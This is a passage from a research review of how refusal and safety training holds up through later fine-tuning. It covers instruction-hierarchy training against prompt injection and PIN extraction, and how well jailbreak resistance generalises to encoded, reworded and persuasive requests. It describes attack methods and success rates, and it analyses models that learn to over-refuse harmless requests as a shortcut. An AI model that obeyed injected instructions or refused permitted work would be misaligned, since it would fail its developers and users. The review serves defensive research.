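| 1,000 most similar | 21.7 | 48.3 | 55.0 |
| 1,000 random | 21.7 | 56.3 | 48.7 |
| 1,000 least similar | 21.3 | 45.3 | 47.7 |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.0 | 44.7 | 39.0 |
| 5,000 random | 6.7 | 41.3 | 36.7 |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.7 | 39.7 | 35.7 |
| All (about 7,700) | 3.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 |

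The least similar examples produced the most durable refusals in every comparison of equal-sized sets here, and again with the 13B model. They beat the most similar examples by 3 to 10.3 points. The scores are consistent with a test of 300 requests, which would give each difference a standard error of about four points, so the agreement across all eight comparisons is stronger evidence than any single gap. Random examples did not always fall between the two, and with 1,000 examples and Alpaca they did worst.

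The largest gap, 80.3% against 70.0%, comes from the 13B model after SAMSum. It probably overstates the effect on durability, because the 13B models with similar safety data gave more harmful answers even before any later training (16.7% against 10.3% for those with dissimilar data, averaged over the later tasks). The 7B models had no such difference at the start, so their gaps of 3 to 7 points are better estimates of the effect.

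The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. Using the whole set instead of 1,000 random examples lowered the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca by 24 percentage points. With the 1,000 examples, the rate was 56.3%, no better than that of a model with no safety training.

Hsiung and colleagues attribute the effect of similarity to shared parameters. If safety examples and later examples produce similar internal states, later training mostly changes the same weights that produce refusals. Those changes improve summaries or answers, but they gradually overwrite the refusals because the new data includes no examples that preserve them. To test this explanation, the team tracked models during fine-tuning on openly harmful data. After 15 steps, the model with similar safety data gave harmful answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the model with dissimilar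 data. This result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't show which weights changed.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) agrees that the loss depends on the task but denies that similarity explains it. It cites work in which the direction that examples push the model's parameters predicted the damage when simple similarity did not. Guo, Chen and colleagues also tested this account by fine-tuning on Alpaca examples chosen to conflict least with safety. These still raised the Llama model's attack success to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. With a second way of choosing examples, the benefit was smaller, and for one version of the model the chosen examples did more damage than random ones. The choice of data therefore seems to affect how bad the loss is more than whether it happens.

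These accounts are compatible. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several more, including that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, and that safe models occupy a limited region of parameter space and later training can move a model out of it.

### The training objective

The objective is the quantity that training tries to improve, and it offers another way to limit the loss. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six objectives on harmless data about school mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. Two were supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). The other four work as follows:

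- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines supervised fine-tuning with DPO's comparison of preferred and rejected answers. Its loss is L − λ log σ(Δ), where L is the supervised loss, Δ is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, σ squeezes Δ into the range from 0 to 1, and λ sets the weight of the comparison.
- KL-regularised fine-tuning adds a penalty for drifting from the original model, measured by KL divergence.
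- Conditional fine-tuning puts a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" before each prompt and uses the label again when the model is in use.
- Inoculation prompting rewrites some training prompts so that they openly request a bad behaviour, such as a logical fallacy. The hope is that the model will link the behaviour to the request and not show it elsewhere.

All runs used LoRA, with budgets from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. The evaluation then used five known jailbreaks, so the results measure jailbreak resistance rather than refusal of plain requests.

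At 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the training objective made little difference to attack success, and the model family mattered more. From about 200,000 tokens, attack success rose fastest with supervised fine-tuning and DPO and stayed lowest with ORPO. At 800,000 tokens of mathematics, the ORPO model had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the test problems. Inoculation prompting gave an attack success rate of 9.3% with 73.5% of the problems solved, which most developers would probably prefer.

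After a short run, every version is still close to the model it started from, so the objective has little effect. For example, when the trained model matches the original, the KL penalty and its slope are both zero, so the penalty can't affect the first update. Its effect grows as the model moves away. Over a long run, supervised fine-tuning keeps rewarding the model for completing tasks, with nothing to oppose a general habit of compliance, while ORPO keeps penalizing unsafe answers. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that DPO does worse because it rewards only the gap between two answers and has no supervised term to keep the model close to good ones. They present these explanations as hypotheses.

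The evidence that the fine-tuning objective matters comes from the largest budgets, and the averages across all budgets give it much weaker support. On mathematics, KL-regularised fine-tuning had the worst average, at 11.5%, although it is one of the methods meant to limit the damage. Supervised fine-tuning averaged 8.5% and ORPO 6.8%. On the other three subjects, every method averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of almost two percentage points.

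Those budgets are also small by ordinary standards. Pandey and colleagues count about 6.6 million tokens in Alpaca, so 800,000 tokens is roughly an eighth of the single pass that Qi and colleagues used. The data also differed slightly between objectives, since ORPO and DPO received unsafe answers as rejected examples and supervised fine-tuning did not. Some of ORPO's advantage may come from that extra safety information, though DPO had it too and gained little.

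Protecting one property didn't always protect another. On questions designed to detect narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness, models trained with inoculation prompting drifted about as much as those trained with supervised fine-tuning, while ORPO and KL-regularised models barely drifted. Reinforcement learning may be gentler than any of the six. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* argues that training on automatically checkable rewards maintains safety guardrails, which would fit the smaller drift Lambert describes.

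### Agents that stayed careful

Researchers usually define safety in chat as declining harmful requests. Plaut's *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* studied agents that mostly receive legitimate requests and can do harm by carrying them out carelessly. It used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Another model gives the agent separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

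In one task, a user asks to increase a patient's medication dose but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a number and entered it in the record, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, the same model asked the user to confirm the dose, scoring 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

Plaut expected to start with safe models and find that helpfulness training made them less safe. But the open models tended to act at the first opportunity and scored badly from the start, so Plaut had to train them for safety first. The training data came from 27 language models, each of which attempted every task. Plaut paired attempts where one scored at least two points higher than the other on the chosen measure, then used DPO with LoRA to train four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on these pairs. Half the tasks were for training and half for testing. Two graders scored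 the attempts, and each trained model was tested with the grader whose scores had not been used to train it.

To measure how much safety survived, Plaut compared three versions of each model:

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only).

If helpfulness training alone gave a safety score of 1, safety training alone gave 2, and safety followed by helpfulness gave 1.84, persistence would be 84%, which was the average at both training strengths Plaut tried. When safety training came second, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gains survived, which is hard to distinguish from none.

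Safety persisted, but across all the training recipes, models that gained safety lost helpfulness in rough proportion. A straight line relating the two changes accounted for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training on both measures at once produced a model that fell on the same line, so it did not remove the tradeoff.

### Why chat refusals and agent caution differ

Applying Plaut's formula to Hsiung and colleagues' numbers puts the two kinds of experiment on a similar scale. Their 7B model with the full safety set gave harmful answers 3.3% of the time before fine-tuning on Alpaca and 32.3% after it. The model with no safety training gave them 55.3% of the time after Alpaca. Measured against that 55.3%, the benefit of safety training fell from 52 points to 23, a persistence of 44%. Persistence was 50% with SAMSum, and about zero when the model was trained on 1,000 random safety examples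 and then Alpaca. The comparison is rough because the scoring and tasks differ, but it suggests that refusals in chat were less durable than caution in agents, and that both weakened.

The best explanation may be that the two kinds of training count different things as helpful. Asking for a missing dose typically earns 2 out of 3 for helpfulness on ToolEmu, so helpfulness training only weakly discourages asking. Plaut suggests that safety training may leave an agent already close to a good strategy for helpfulness. Refusing a harmful request has no such overlap with answering it, and Alpaca contains no examples in which declining is the right response.

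The training method probably contributes less. Plaut used DPO, which limits how far a model moves from its starting point, but the safety stage had the same limit and still changed the models a great deal. In *Objective Matters*, DPO weakened jailbreak resistance nearly as quickly as supervised fine-tuning did. Similarity between the training tasks doesn't explain the difference either. Plaut's two stages used the same 72 tasks, which on Hsiung and colleagues' account should have made safety especially fragile.

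Another possibility is that the safety gains survived because Plaut's helpfulness training was ineffective. Plaut doubts this but has not ruled it out.

### Why the line is not a limit

The R² of 0.77 describes only the models that Plaut trained. It doesn't rule out a better model, and the training data contained better behaviour. Across the attempts in the data, safety and helpfulness were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01). Agents that used their tools to gather information before acting typically scored 3 on both. One grader gave GPT-5 averages of 2.62 for safety and 2.49 for helpfulness, compared with 1.39 and 2.25 for Llama 3.1 8B. A small model may not be able to copy everything GPT-5 does, but checking a record before changing it is not especially difficult.

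Training on safety and helpfulness together was also a weak attempt to escape the trade-off between them. The joint dataset had 2,093 pairs with one grader and 3,580 with the other, while every single-measure dataset had more than 10,000. The rule for choosing joint pairs made this worse, because it required the two attempts' average scores to differ by at least 2. A perfect attempt averages 3, so it could be paired only with attempts averaging 1 or less. A reckless success (0 for safety, 3 for helpfulness) and a flat refusal (3 for safety, 0 for helpfulness) both average 1.5. The rule therefore excluded the comparisons that would have taught the model to prefer a careful success over either extreme.

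In the chat experiments, Hsiung and colleagues also reduced harmful answers with little loss of task quality by adding safety examples to the later training data. When these examples amounted to 3% of the SAMSum data, harmful answers from the 7B model first trained on 5,000 dissimilar safety examples fell from 35.7% to 2.0%, while its summary score stayed at about 50%. On Alpaca, the same addition cut harmful answers from 39.7% to 17.3%, and answer quality went from 6.78 to 6.68 out of 10. Most of the apparent loss of safety from helpfulness training on SAMSum therefore came from leaving refusals out of the later training. But summary quality doesn't measure over-refusal, so part of the improvement could still be extra caution.

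## Training models to rank conflicting instructions

Unlike Alpaca's training data, the data for the instruction hierarchy consists largely of examples in which the model should withhold something. The model receives two conflicting instructions and is rewarded for following the higher-ranked one, so it practises both obeying and declining. If this training also made the model better at refusing harmful requests, developers could improve safety with exercises about PINs and banned words.

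### The rule, applied to the PIN

Guo and colleagues write the hierarchy as an operation on sets of replies. B₀ is the set of all possible replies, and C₁, C₂, C₃ and C₄ are the sets of replies that satisfy the system, developer, user and tool instructions. Going down the ranks, each step i gives a new set of allowed replies:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

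The symbol ∩ denotes the replies that two sets share. Suppose the system message forbids revealing the PIN 1234, the developer wants one-line answers, the user asks for the PIN, and a web page contains a hidden request for an advertisement.

| Role | Instruction | Allowed replies after this step |
|---|---|---|
| System | Do not reveal 1234 | Replies without 1234 |
| Developer | Answer in one line | One-line replies without 1234 |
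| User | Tell me the PIN | No change, since no allowed reply contains 1234 |
| Tool | Include an advertisement | One-line replies without 1234 that include an advertisement |

The user's request has no effect, but the advertisement remains because no higher-ranked instruction forbids it. Applied literally, the rule stops only prompt injections that conflict with a higher-ranked instruction. A developer has to stop the rest by adding an instruction to treat web pages purely as information, or by training the model to do so by default.

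The rule excludes needless refusals. If the user asks for a one-line poem instead of the PIN, only poems remain in the set of allowed responses, which rules out "I can't help with that." But a grader that checks only the system's instruction would still pass that refusal, so the model could learn to refuse as a shortcut.

### Following instructions without ranking them

A model can be good at following instructions but bad at ranking them. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models 1,200 prompts, each combining an everyday task with two formatting demands that no reply could meet together. In one, the system message asked for at least ten sentences and the user asked for fewer than five. When the models received only one demand, they met it between 74.8% and 90.8% of the time. When the demands conflicted, the models followed the system message, on average, in between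 9.6% (Qwen-7B) and 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of replies.

Larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-4o averaged 40.8%, lower than its smaller version. Llama-70B met 89.9% of single demands in short prompts but followed the system message in only 16.4% of conflicts on average. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message helped some models, including GPT-4o, which rose from 47.0% to 63.8% on the short prompts.

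Geng and colleagues also put both demands in the user's message, attributing one to a large majority of experts and the other to a minority. Among replies that met exactly one demand, GPT-4o mini followed the majority 77.8% of the time, whereas it had followed the system message in only 47.5% of such replies in the original test. Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn social hierarchies in pre-training, and that these influence them more than the system and user roles they learn later. If so, a claim of authority in a user's message could outweigh the system message's real authority.

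All six models are now old, and the conflicts involved only formatting, so the study doesn't show how often a user could override a safety rule. The two OpenAI models had the highest averages. When they acknowledged a conflict, they almost never followed the lower-ranked demand. Geng and colleagues think this likely comes from OpenAI's training on the hierarchy.

### OpenAI's first version

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced training that teaches models to rank conflicting instructions in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They compared existing models to a computer that runs every program with full administrator rights, because text from a stranger's web page had as much authority in these models as the developer's instructions.

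They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to reply as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they usually trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, and to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed. They treated every instruction in web results as conflicting, which avoids the problem with the hidden advertisement but also makes the model ignore instructions a user might want it to follow.

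The baseline was a copy of the model that received similar fine-tuning on general data without the hierarchy examples. The trained model was 63% better than the baseline at resisting attempts to extract the system message and over 30% better at resisting jailbreaks, although jailbreak examples were deliberately left out of the hierarchy data.

Learning to rank instructions may not explain the jailbreak result, even though it looks like positive transfer. Wallace and colleagues placed the jailbreaks in the system message, which has the highest rank. No higher instruction forbade the harmful answers, so following the hierarchy would not have led the model to withhold them. The training may instead have taught the model to refuse anything that resembled an attack.

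The over-refusal results support this explanation. On most tests, the trained model followed harmless instructions nearly as well as the baseline, but it did worse on two. One used harmless requests wrapped in known jailbreak prompts, and the other used permissible questions about the system message. Wallace and colleagues designed both to catch this kind of mistake and expected more training data to fix it.

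### Simple tasks and a persistent attacker

*IH-Challenge*, a 2026 dataset by Guo and colleagues, addresses three problems with this kind of training. A model may fail because the task is difficult, which reveals little about how it ranks instructions. It may learn to refuse whenever a prompt looks suspicious. If another language model grades the replies, it may grade them wrongly. In one example, the system message allowed only the labels "positive", "negative" and "neutral", and a lower-ranked message asked for a capital letter. The model correctly answered "positive", but the grader marked the attack as successful.

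Guo and colleagues therefore chose tasks that are easy apart from the conflict and that a short program can grade. A language model wrote each task, including the high-ranking instruction, a blank space for a lower-ranked message, the grading program, and sample replies that should pass or fail. The team kept only tasks whose programs graded the samples correctly, then reviewed them by hand. The tasks fall into four groups:

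- Single-constraint tasks impose one rule, such as including the word "kiwi" or keeping a PIN secret.
- Multi-constraint tasks combine between two and six of these rules.
- Input-conditioned tasks ask the model to find something in a message and report it in a fixed format, such as "city=Rome".
- Anti-over-refusal tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden. For example, the system message protects a real PIN, and the user asks for a made-up one to test some software.

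During training, the adaptive attacker described earlier fills in the blank space. Its parameters never change, but its messages become harder to resist because it develops them against the model as it improves. The model in training then writes several replies to the final message, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of those that pass. On anti-over-refusal tasks, the attacker must make an allowed request look forbidden without changing what it asks for. Guo and colleagues also mixed in a small number of ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, to preserve the model's other skills.

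Some of the tasks resemble ordinary content policies, with rules against swearing or giving out phone numbers and email addresses, but none concerns weapons.

### What GPT-5-Mini gained and lost

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on these tasks and compared the result with the original model.

| | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Human attackers' success rate | 36.2% | 11.7% |
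| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public prompt-injection test | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Unsafe behaviour, tested with a safety specification | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Chat win rate against the older model o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The human attacks are the best evidence that the training itself worked. OpenAI recruited 127 people, let them refine their attacks, and usually offered $510 for each combination of model and task type, to be shared among those who succeeded. They averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original, yet their success rate was 24.5 percentage points lower against the trained model. The standard error of that difference is about 3.5 points if the tasks are independent. But the tasks were of the same types as in training, such as extracting a PIN, so the result is not evidence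 that the training transfers to harmful requests.

The model was still vulnerable to attack. When Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a fixed copy of it, the attacker's success rate gradually rose. Adding a second copy of the model to check the replies slowed this attacker and lowered the human attackers' success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%, though that drop is less than two standard errors.

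The gains also varied between tests. The score on the internal prompt-injection test rose to 1.00, but that test used a fixed set of attacks, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle new ones. The gain on CyberSecEval 2 was only 0.03. Robustness rose from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between system and user instructions but stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer instructions.

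The chat win rate is how often the trained model's answers beat o1's on questions like those people ask ChatGPT. Guo and colleagues use it to measure instruction following, and by that measure the training made instruction following worse. But the score on System IFEval, which tests instructions in the system message, rose from 0.92 to 0.96. The model seems to have become better at obeying strict constraints while its everyday answers became less appealing. Its scores on a graduate-level science exam and a mathematics competition were almost unchanged, so it didn't lose knowledge or mathematical skill.

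OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), puts the heading "No capability regressions" above a table that includes the drops in win rate and preference score. The drops are modest but larger than some of the robustness gains OpenAI reports. Without a compute-matched baseline, it isn't clear whether the conflict tasks caused the drops.

### What happens without the anti-over-refusal tasks

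Guo and colleagues also trained versions of the model without some of the task groups. Higher is better in every column.

| Training tasks | Robustness | Over-refusal tests | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| All except anti-over-refusal | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |
| Only multi-constraint and input-conditioned | 0.924 | 0.899 | 0.957 | 0.751 |

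Removing the anti-over-refusal tasks raised safety from 0.957 to 0.974 and also improved robustness, but helpfulness fell from 0.773 to 0.613 and the over-refusal score fell by almost 12 points. An evaluation of only safety and robustness would have made these tasks look harmful.

If the safety score is the share of replies that are safe, unsafe replies fell from 4.3% to 2.6%, a reduction of about two-fifths. A developer could present that as a substantial safety improvement, although the model had mainly become more cautious. It may also have become worse at telling conflicting instructions from compatible ones. Using robustness and the over-refusal score as the two rates in the formula for d′ gives roughly 3.2 with all the tasks and 2.7 without the anti-over-refusal tasks. The calculation is crude because it combines averages from different tests.

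The last row helps identify which tasks caused the over-refusal. A model trained only on multi-constraint and input-conditioned tasks scored 0.957 for safety and 0.751 for helpfulness, almost the same as the full version. Adding the single-constraint tasks raised safety by 1.7 points but cut helpfulness by 13.8. Adding the anti-over-refusal tasks then reversed both changes. The single-constraint tasks were therefore probably the main cause of the over-refusal, perhaps because refusing is an easy way to pass many of them. A refusal can't pass a task that requires the reply "city=Rome", and it will often fail a task with six rules. If this is right, choosing tasks that a refusal can't pass may prevent much of the over-refusal that the anti-over-refusal tasks were meant to correct. But Guo and colleagues report only one result for each mixture and no error bars, so the smaller differences could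 be noise.

The safety score of 0.957 doesn't match the headline figure of 0.7% unsafe behaviour, which would correspond to a score of 0.993, presumably because the two come from different test conditions. The headline drop of 5.9 points is much larger than the 1.7 points that came with the loss of helpfulness, so extra caution is unlikely to explain the whole drop if helpfulness really stayed level. The paper describes helpfulness in slightly different ways, as having improved, as maintained by the model, and as something that adding a safety specification "largely preserves".

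### Does the safety gain depend on a written policy?

The drop to 0.7% came from tests in which the system message contained a safety specification. Guo and colleagues wrote a separate policy for each category of harmful content, and they report in an appendix that a single policy for all categories produced the same improvement. The announcement's term for the effect, "safety steerability", is more precise than "a general improvement in safety" would be.

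The set rule can't block a harmful request that the higher-ranked messages don't address. If a user asks for a toxin recipe and no higher-ranked message covers such requests, the allowed set shrinks to replies that supply the recipe. A model that followed the hierarchy and had no other safety training would have to provide it.

Separating the effects of the training and the specification requires testing both the original and trained models with and without the specification. In the paper, the trained model with the specification is safer than the original with or without it, but the text gives no score for the trained model without it. If that model were safer than the original, the training would have changed what the model refuses on its own; otherwise, it would only have made the model better at obeying policies. According to one caption, adding the specification substantially improves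 the trained model's safety while largely preserving its helpfulness, which suggests that much of the benefit depends on the specification.

Better safety scores in the personal data category may partly reflect direct practice, because the training included a rule against revealing phone numbers and email addresses. The test's illicit activity category has no such close match among the training tasks, so its scores are better evidence of transfer.

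The paper reports no separate result for biological or chemical weapons. Its safety test is OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations that resemble real use. OpenAI's October 2025 list of categories for this test includes extremism, self-harm, and violent and non-violent illicit behaviour, but nothing specific to biology or chemistry. A table for the newer GPT-5.5 Instant also has a broad category for violent illicit behaviour. Requests about chemical weapons might fall under it, but the category's average could improve without any change in how the model handles those requests. OpenAI also built the test around cases its models were handling badly, so the original 6.6% doesn't mean that one in fifteen ordinary conversations was unsafe.

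For requests about weapons, the severity of a mistake also matters. In *IH-Challenge*, leaving out the word "kiwi" and revealing a secret PIN count equally as failures. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that violations at the top of a hierarchy are inherently more serious. It uses a five-level hierarchy and states that no earlier published method trains more than three or four levels or builds severity into the training objective.

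A safety gain that depends on the system message is still useful to a company that controls that message, because the company can update the safety policy in it without retraining the model. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can write their own system message and leave the policy out.

### A test on open models

In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on five open models outside OpenAI. They took 7,192 prompts with formatting rules and had Claude rewrite half of the user messages to conflict with the system message. For example, one system message asked for at least eight highlighted sections, while the rewritten user message asked for no special formatting. The models had to reason about how the two instructions related before answering, and reinforcement learning rewarded them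 if a program confirmed that they had met the system message's requirement.

The training data contained no safety examples. To test safety, Zheng and colleagues added a policy to the system message that told the model, among other things, not to answer questions about dangerous issues such as building bombs. They then ran the models on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. The models compared in the table all received the same policy and the same prompt telling them to check for conflicts, so they differ only in their training.

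| Model | Attack success before | After training without conflicts | After training with conflicts | Harmless requests answered, before and after training with conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 73.3% | 61.5% | 54.7% | 98.4%, 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.1% | 58.0% | 41.3% | 99.2%, 97.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.6% | 41.1% | 31.8% | 98.4%, 96.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38.2% | not reported | 24.0% | 98.8%, 96.4% |
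| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 88.1% | 94.5% | 71.1% | 98.4%, 96.0% |

Training with conflicts lowered attack success by 14 to 23 points. All five models also answered slightly fewer harmless requests, by at most 2.4 points. The scores are consistent with a test of 250 harmless requests, which would make the largest drop six requests. Extra caution therefore seems to explain little of the improvement, although Zheng and colleagues say that isolating its effect properly would need more experiments. Even after training, three of the five models gave harmful answers to more than 40% of the disguised requests.

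The models in the column for training without conflicts were trained on the same number of examples, but all of their instructions were compatible. This is close to the compute-matched baseline that Guo and colleagues lacked. Training on conflicts lowered attack success by a further 7 to 23 points, so the conflicts had an effect beyond that of additional training. In another control, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with random rewards, and its attack success rose to 73.8%.

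Plain instruction-following training also lowered attack success by 6 to 12 points for the three Qwen models tested. Fine-tuning models on Alpaca had the opposite effect. The policy in the system message probably accounts for part of the difference, because a model that gets better at following instructions will also better follow any policy it is given. But plain instruction-following training raised attack success for Phi-4-mini-reasoning from 88.1% to 94.5%.

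Much of the overall improvement came from the prompt. Qwen3-8B with reasoning but no policy had an attack success rate of 86.7%. Adding the policy lowered it by about 16 points, an instruction to check for conflicts by another 6, and training by a further 23. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues report a result for a trained model without the policy. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, adding the policy before training raised attack success from 29.7% to 37.3%. The policy ends with a statement that the model is "first and foremost" a helpful assistant, which may have worked against the earlier rules.

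Models can refuse harmful requests without ranking instructions well. Without any policy, Qwen3-8B correctly resolved only 34.8% of conflicts on IHEval, a test of the hierarchy, but gave harmful answers to only 14.4% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. Its refusals must have come mainly from earlier safety training. Before the new training, the larger Qwen3.6 model resolved 91.0% of IHEval conflicts when prompted to check for them, so recent models can rank instructions much better than those in *Control Illusion*.

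Over-refusal also appeared when Zheng and colleagues trained and tested Qwen3-14B without letting it reason first. Its attack success rate fell to 0.15%, by far the lowest of any version, but it answered only 12.8% of harmless requests. Qwen3-8B without reasoning had an attack success rate of 27.6% and answered 77.6% of harmless requests. Guo and colleagues consider the dataset more prone to over-refusal than theirs, and note that its conflicting messages are fixed in advance, so they don't adapt as the model improves.

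Zheng and colleagues also used LoRA to train Qwen3-8B to imitate reasoning and answers from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Attacks on this version succeeded 19.6% of the time, compared with 41.3% after reinforcement learning, and it still answered 96.0% of harmless requests. But its score on a mathematics test fell from 93.4% to 85.8%, while reinforcement learning left that ability intact. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the imitation dataset was much larger, with about 60,000 examples, and gpt-oss-120b may have passed on some of its own safety training.

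Resistance to jailbreaks and resistance to prompt injection can move in opposite directions, as they did in Phi-4-mini-reasoning. Training the model on conflicting instructions lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks by 17 points, but the success rate of prompt injections on another test, TensorTrust, rose from 39.5% to 57.9%. The share of ordinary TensorTrust requests the model handled correctly also rose, from 33.3% to 71.7%. Before this training, the model probably resisted many injections only because it carried out so few instructions of any kind.

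## From refusing plain requests to refusing disguised ones

Refusal training usually starts with plainly harmful requests. If the refusals carry over to requests that are disguised, in another language or on an unfamiliar subject, the developer gets jailbreak resistance with little extra work. The mismatched generalisation hypothesis predicts that refusals often won't carry over to such requests.

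Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 base models on 5,000 illegal requests with refusals and 30,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers. GPT-4o wrote all the answers, and the training data contained no jailbreaks. The table gives attack success rates on plain requests and on four kinds of disguise.

| Requests | 8B model, one answer | 8B model, 64 answers, all harmful | 70B model, one answer |
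|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Jailbreak prompts collected online | 45.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% |
| Encoded | 58.0% | 16.5% | 94.5% |
| Reworded | 50.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Persuasive | 92.0% | 32.0% | 72.0% |

Both models refused nearly every plain request but gave harmful answers to between 40% and 94.5% of the disguised ones. The larger model did much worse on encoded requests, perhaps because it could decode more of them. The team also trained the models differently, using LoRA for the 70B model and adjusting every parameter of the 8B one.

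Training on more refusals did not reliably help. An 8B model trained on only 800 refusals and 2,500 helpful answers resisted three of the four disguises better than the model in the table. For example, the collected jailbreak prompts succeeded against it 31.5% of the time, compared with 45.5% for the model in the table. That model's dataset had about six times as many refusals but twelve times as many helpful answers, so it may have strengthened the tendency to answer more than the tendency to refuse.

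### Does the model know better?

The middle column of the table comes from a test of why the refusals didn't carry over to disguised requests. Wang, Qin and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each request and counted an attack as successful only if all 64 were harmful. By that measure, the success rate against the 8B model fell from 58% to 16.5% for encoded requests and from 92% to 32% for persuasive ones. These rates don't measure how secure the model is, because a real attacker who tries 64 times needs only one harmful answer.

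Sampling many answers to a disguised request may reveal whether the model knows what the request is for. A model that had no idea would have no reason to refuse, however many answers it wrote. If safe answers keep turning up among the samples, the model probably has the relevant knowledge, and training has failed to make it use that knowledge consistently. This is a better problem for a developer to have than missing knowledge, because fixing it might need only a better way of training on the requests the developer already has, rather than new data about every disguise.

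Wang, Qin and colleagues put the argument in terms of an informal bound from research on how models cope with unfamiliar data:

error on disguised requests ≤ error on plain requests + d + λ.

Here d is the distance between the model's internal representations of plain and disguised requests, and λ is the error that would remain even if the model used its abilities perfectly. Error on plain requests is only 3.5%, and the sampling results suggest that λ is fairly small, which leaves d as the main source of the failures. In the team's plots of internal states, disguised harmful requests overlapped with harmless ones, while plain harmful requests were separate.

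The sampling test is lenient, though. A model that gives a safe answer only 5% of the time has a 96% chance of giving at least one in 64 independent tries. An answer also counts as safe if it contains nothing harmful, so a model that misread an encoded request and wrote nonsense would pass. A useful control would disguise harmless requests the same way and count how often the model refuses them. If it refused them just as often, the safe answers would be evidence of randomness rather than knowledge.

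### Reasoning before answering

If a model already has the knowledge, training it to think about a request before answering should help. Wang, Qin and colleagues gave GPT-4o each harmful request with guidelines for reasoning about it, such as breaking the problem into steps. They kept the responses that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal. They then removed the guidelines from the prompts and trained the Llama models on the requests, the reasoning and the refusals.

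The training data still contained no disguised requests, but attack success against the 8B model fell to 4% for the collected jailbreak prompts, 0% for encoded requests, 17% for reworded ones and 44% for persuasive ones. The 70B model improved more than the 8B one against the collected jailbreak prompts and encoded requests, but less against reworded and persuasive ones. An automated attacker that revised its prompts still succeeded 68% of the time against the 8B model, down from 96% with plain refusal training.

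Some of the improvement may have come from GPT-4o's knowledge rather than the Llama model's. When the team used DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B to write the reasoning under the same guidelines, reworded requests succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 50% after plain refusal training. Adding guidelines on topics such as user intent and role-play lowered this to 34%. The content of the reasoning matters, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of eliciting what the model already knew.

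The side effects were small. Average scores on coding, mathematics and tool use were two to three points higher than after plain refusal training. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the 8B reasoning model scored 92%, compared with 95% for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 88% for GPT-4o. The team reports no XSTest score for the model with plain refusal training, so it isn't clear whether reasoning increased or reduced over-refusal.

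OpenAI had already used a similar method on its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety specification in the system message, collect the model's reasoning and answers, then remove the specification.
3. Fine-tune the model on the results, so that it learns both the policy and how to apply it.
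4. Use reinforcement learning, with a reward model that can see the policy, to improve the reasoning.

Unlike the models in the hierarchy experiments, a model trained this way doesn't need the policy in its system message, because it has learned the text. In one example, the o1 model decoded a request, recognized the user's attempt to trick it, recalled the policy and refused.

OpenAI reported that o1 was both more resistant to jailbreaks and less likely to refuse harmless requests than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Extra caution alone can't produce both results. But o1 differed from those models in general reasoning ability, and the announcement doesn't include a comparison with a version of o1 trained on ordinary refusals, so it doesn't show how much the policy text contributed or how the safety training affected the model's other skills.

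### Training on disguised requests

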